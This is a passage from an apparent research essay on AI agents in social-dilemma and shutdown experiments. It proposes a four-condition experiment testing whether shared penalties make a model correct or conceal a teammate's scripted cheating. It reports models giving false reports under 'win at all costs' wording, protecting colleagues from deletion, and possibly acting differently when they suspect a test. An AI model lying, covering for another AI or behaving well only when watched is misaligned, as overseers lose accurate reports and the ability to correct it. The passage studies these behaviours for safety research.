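The behaviour depends a good deal on the wording of the instructions. When there was no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18.0 units under the neutral wording alone, but only 0.3 once the instructions added that only its own cash mattered. Reports in the fishery went from accurate to false when the instructions said to win at all costs. In both cases, it would be a mistake to treat behaviour under one set of instructions as a fixed trait of the model.

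A model may also be playing a role it learned from its training data. Those data contain many accounts of public-goods games, and Li and Shirado didn't tell their models how many rounds they would play, partly to avoid prompting textbook strategies. The shutdown experiments give the model a record of a trusted colleague who is about to be dismissed or deleted, and in many stories a decent character would help that colleague. Role-playing would explain the equal protection of humans and AIs just as well as real concern for others would.

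If a model suspects a test, it may do what it thinks the tester wants. The replication on shutdown suggests that smaller models may protect other models more because they are worse at noticing a test. If so, larger models' lower rates would be partly due to caution while observed, and those models might protect one another more in real use. Suspicion could also lead a model to report a teammate that announces its own cheating, because the announcement looks like bait.

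Random assignment deals with part of this problem. If a model is equally suspicious in every condition, its suspicion can't explain why it reports more in one than in another. Suspicion can still distort the comparison if one condition looks more artificial than the rest, or if a suspicious model always reports, so that a penalty can't change how often it does.

### Testing individual and shared penalties

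A direct test would keep the misconduct the same and change only who suffers when people discover it. Each run could put one model beside a scripted teammate that admits to cheating, as in Ozer and colleagues' experiment, but give the model a task it can complete honestly, so that it has no cheating of its own to hide. The model should also be a bystander. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026), for example, the assistant neither helped produce the suspicious messages nor had the job of looking for them.

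The model could then tell the user, ask the teammate to redo the work, vouch for the teammate's work, or continue its own work. The instructions should allow all four and make them equally easy. The teammate should agree to redo the work in some runs and refuse in others, so that private correction works only some of the time.

Researchers would assign each run to one of four penalties:

| Who loses access if people discover the cheating | What the condition tests |
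|---|---|
| Nobody | How the model behaves without any threat |
| The teammate only | Whether the model exposes or shields another when it has nothing at stake |
| The whole team | Whether a shared penalty leads to correction or to concealment |
| The whole team, except a member that reports | Whether an exemption brings back reporting |

If a shared penalty leads to policing, the model should privately correct its teammate more often when the whole team is at risk than when only the teammate is. If it leads to concealment, the model should vouch for the bad work more often. Reports to the user should fall in either case, so researchers couldn't distinguish policing from concealment by measuring reports alone. Because the researchers script the cheating, they would know how much of it went undiscovered, which people watching real AI systems usually don't know.

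The hardest part is arranging a penalty that matters to the model. Losing access could prevent the model from finishing a user's task, so the experiment needn't assume that it values its own survival. Separate runs should tempt the same model to cheat, with and without a penalty for itself. If the threat doesn't change the model's own conduct, its response to a shared penalty will tell us little. Huynh and colleagues' results suggest that many models would fail this check.

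Experiments should also vary the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), a study of contestants whose managers share their fines, concludes that shared liability can reduce cheating if the expected fine is high, but never helps and may increase cheating if it is low. If a mild penalty failed to produce policing, that would therefore not show whether a severe one would also fail.

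The teammate could be a copy of the model, another model from the same company, a model from a different company or a person. Comparing these would show whether similar systems are more likely to excuse each other. Researchers should also vary the instructions and include deliberately misaligned models like Ye and Steinhardt's, since the argument is about misaligned systems.

These experiments would be inexpensive. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in private correction from 30% to 45% of runs would take about 160 runs per condition for each model. Ozer and colleagues paid $51 in model fees to run all 420 of their teams.
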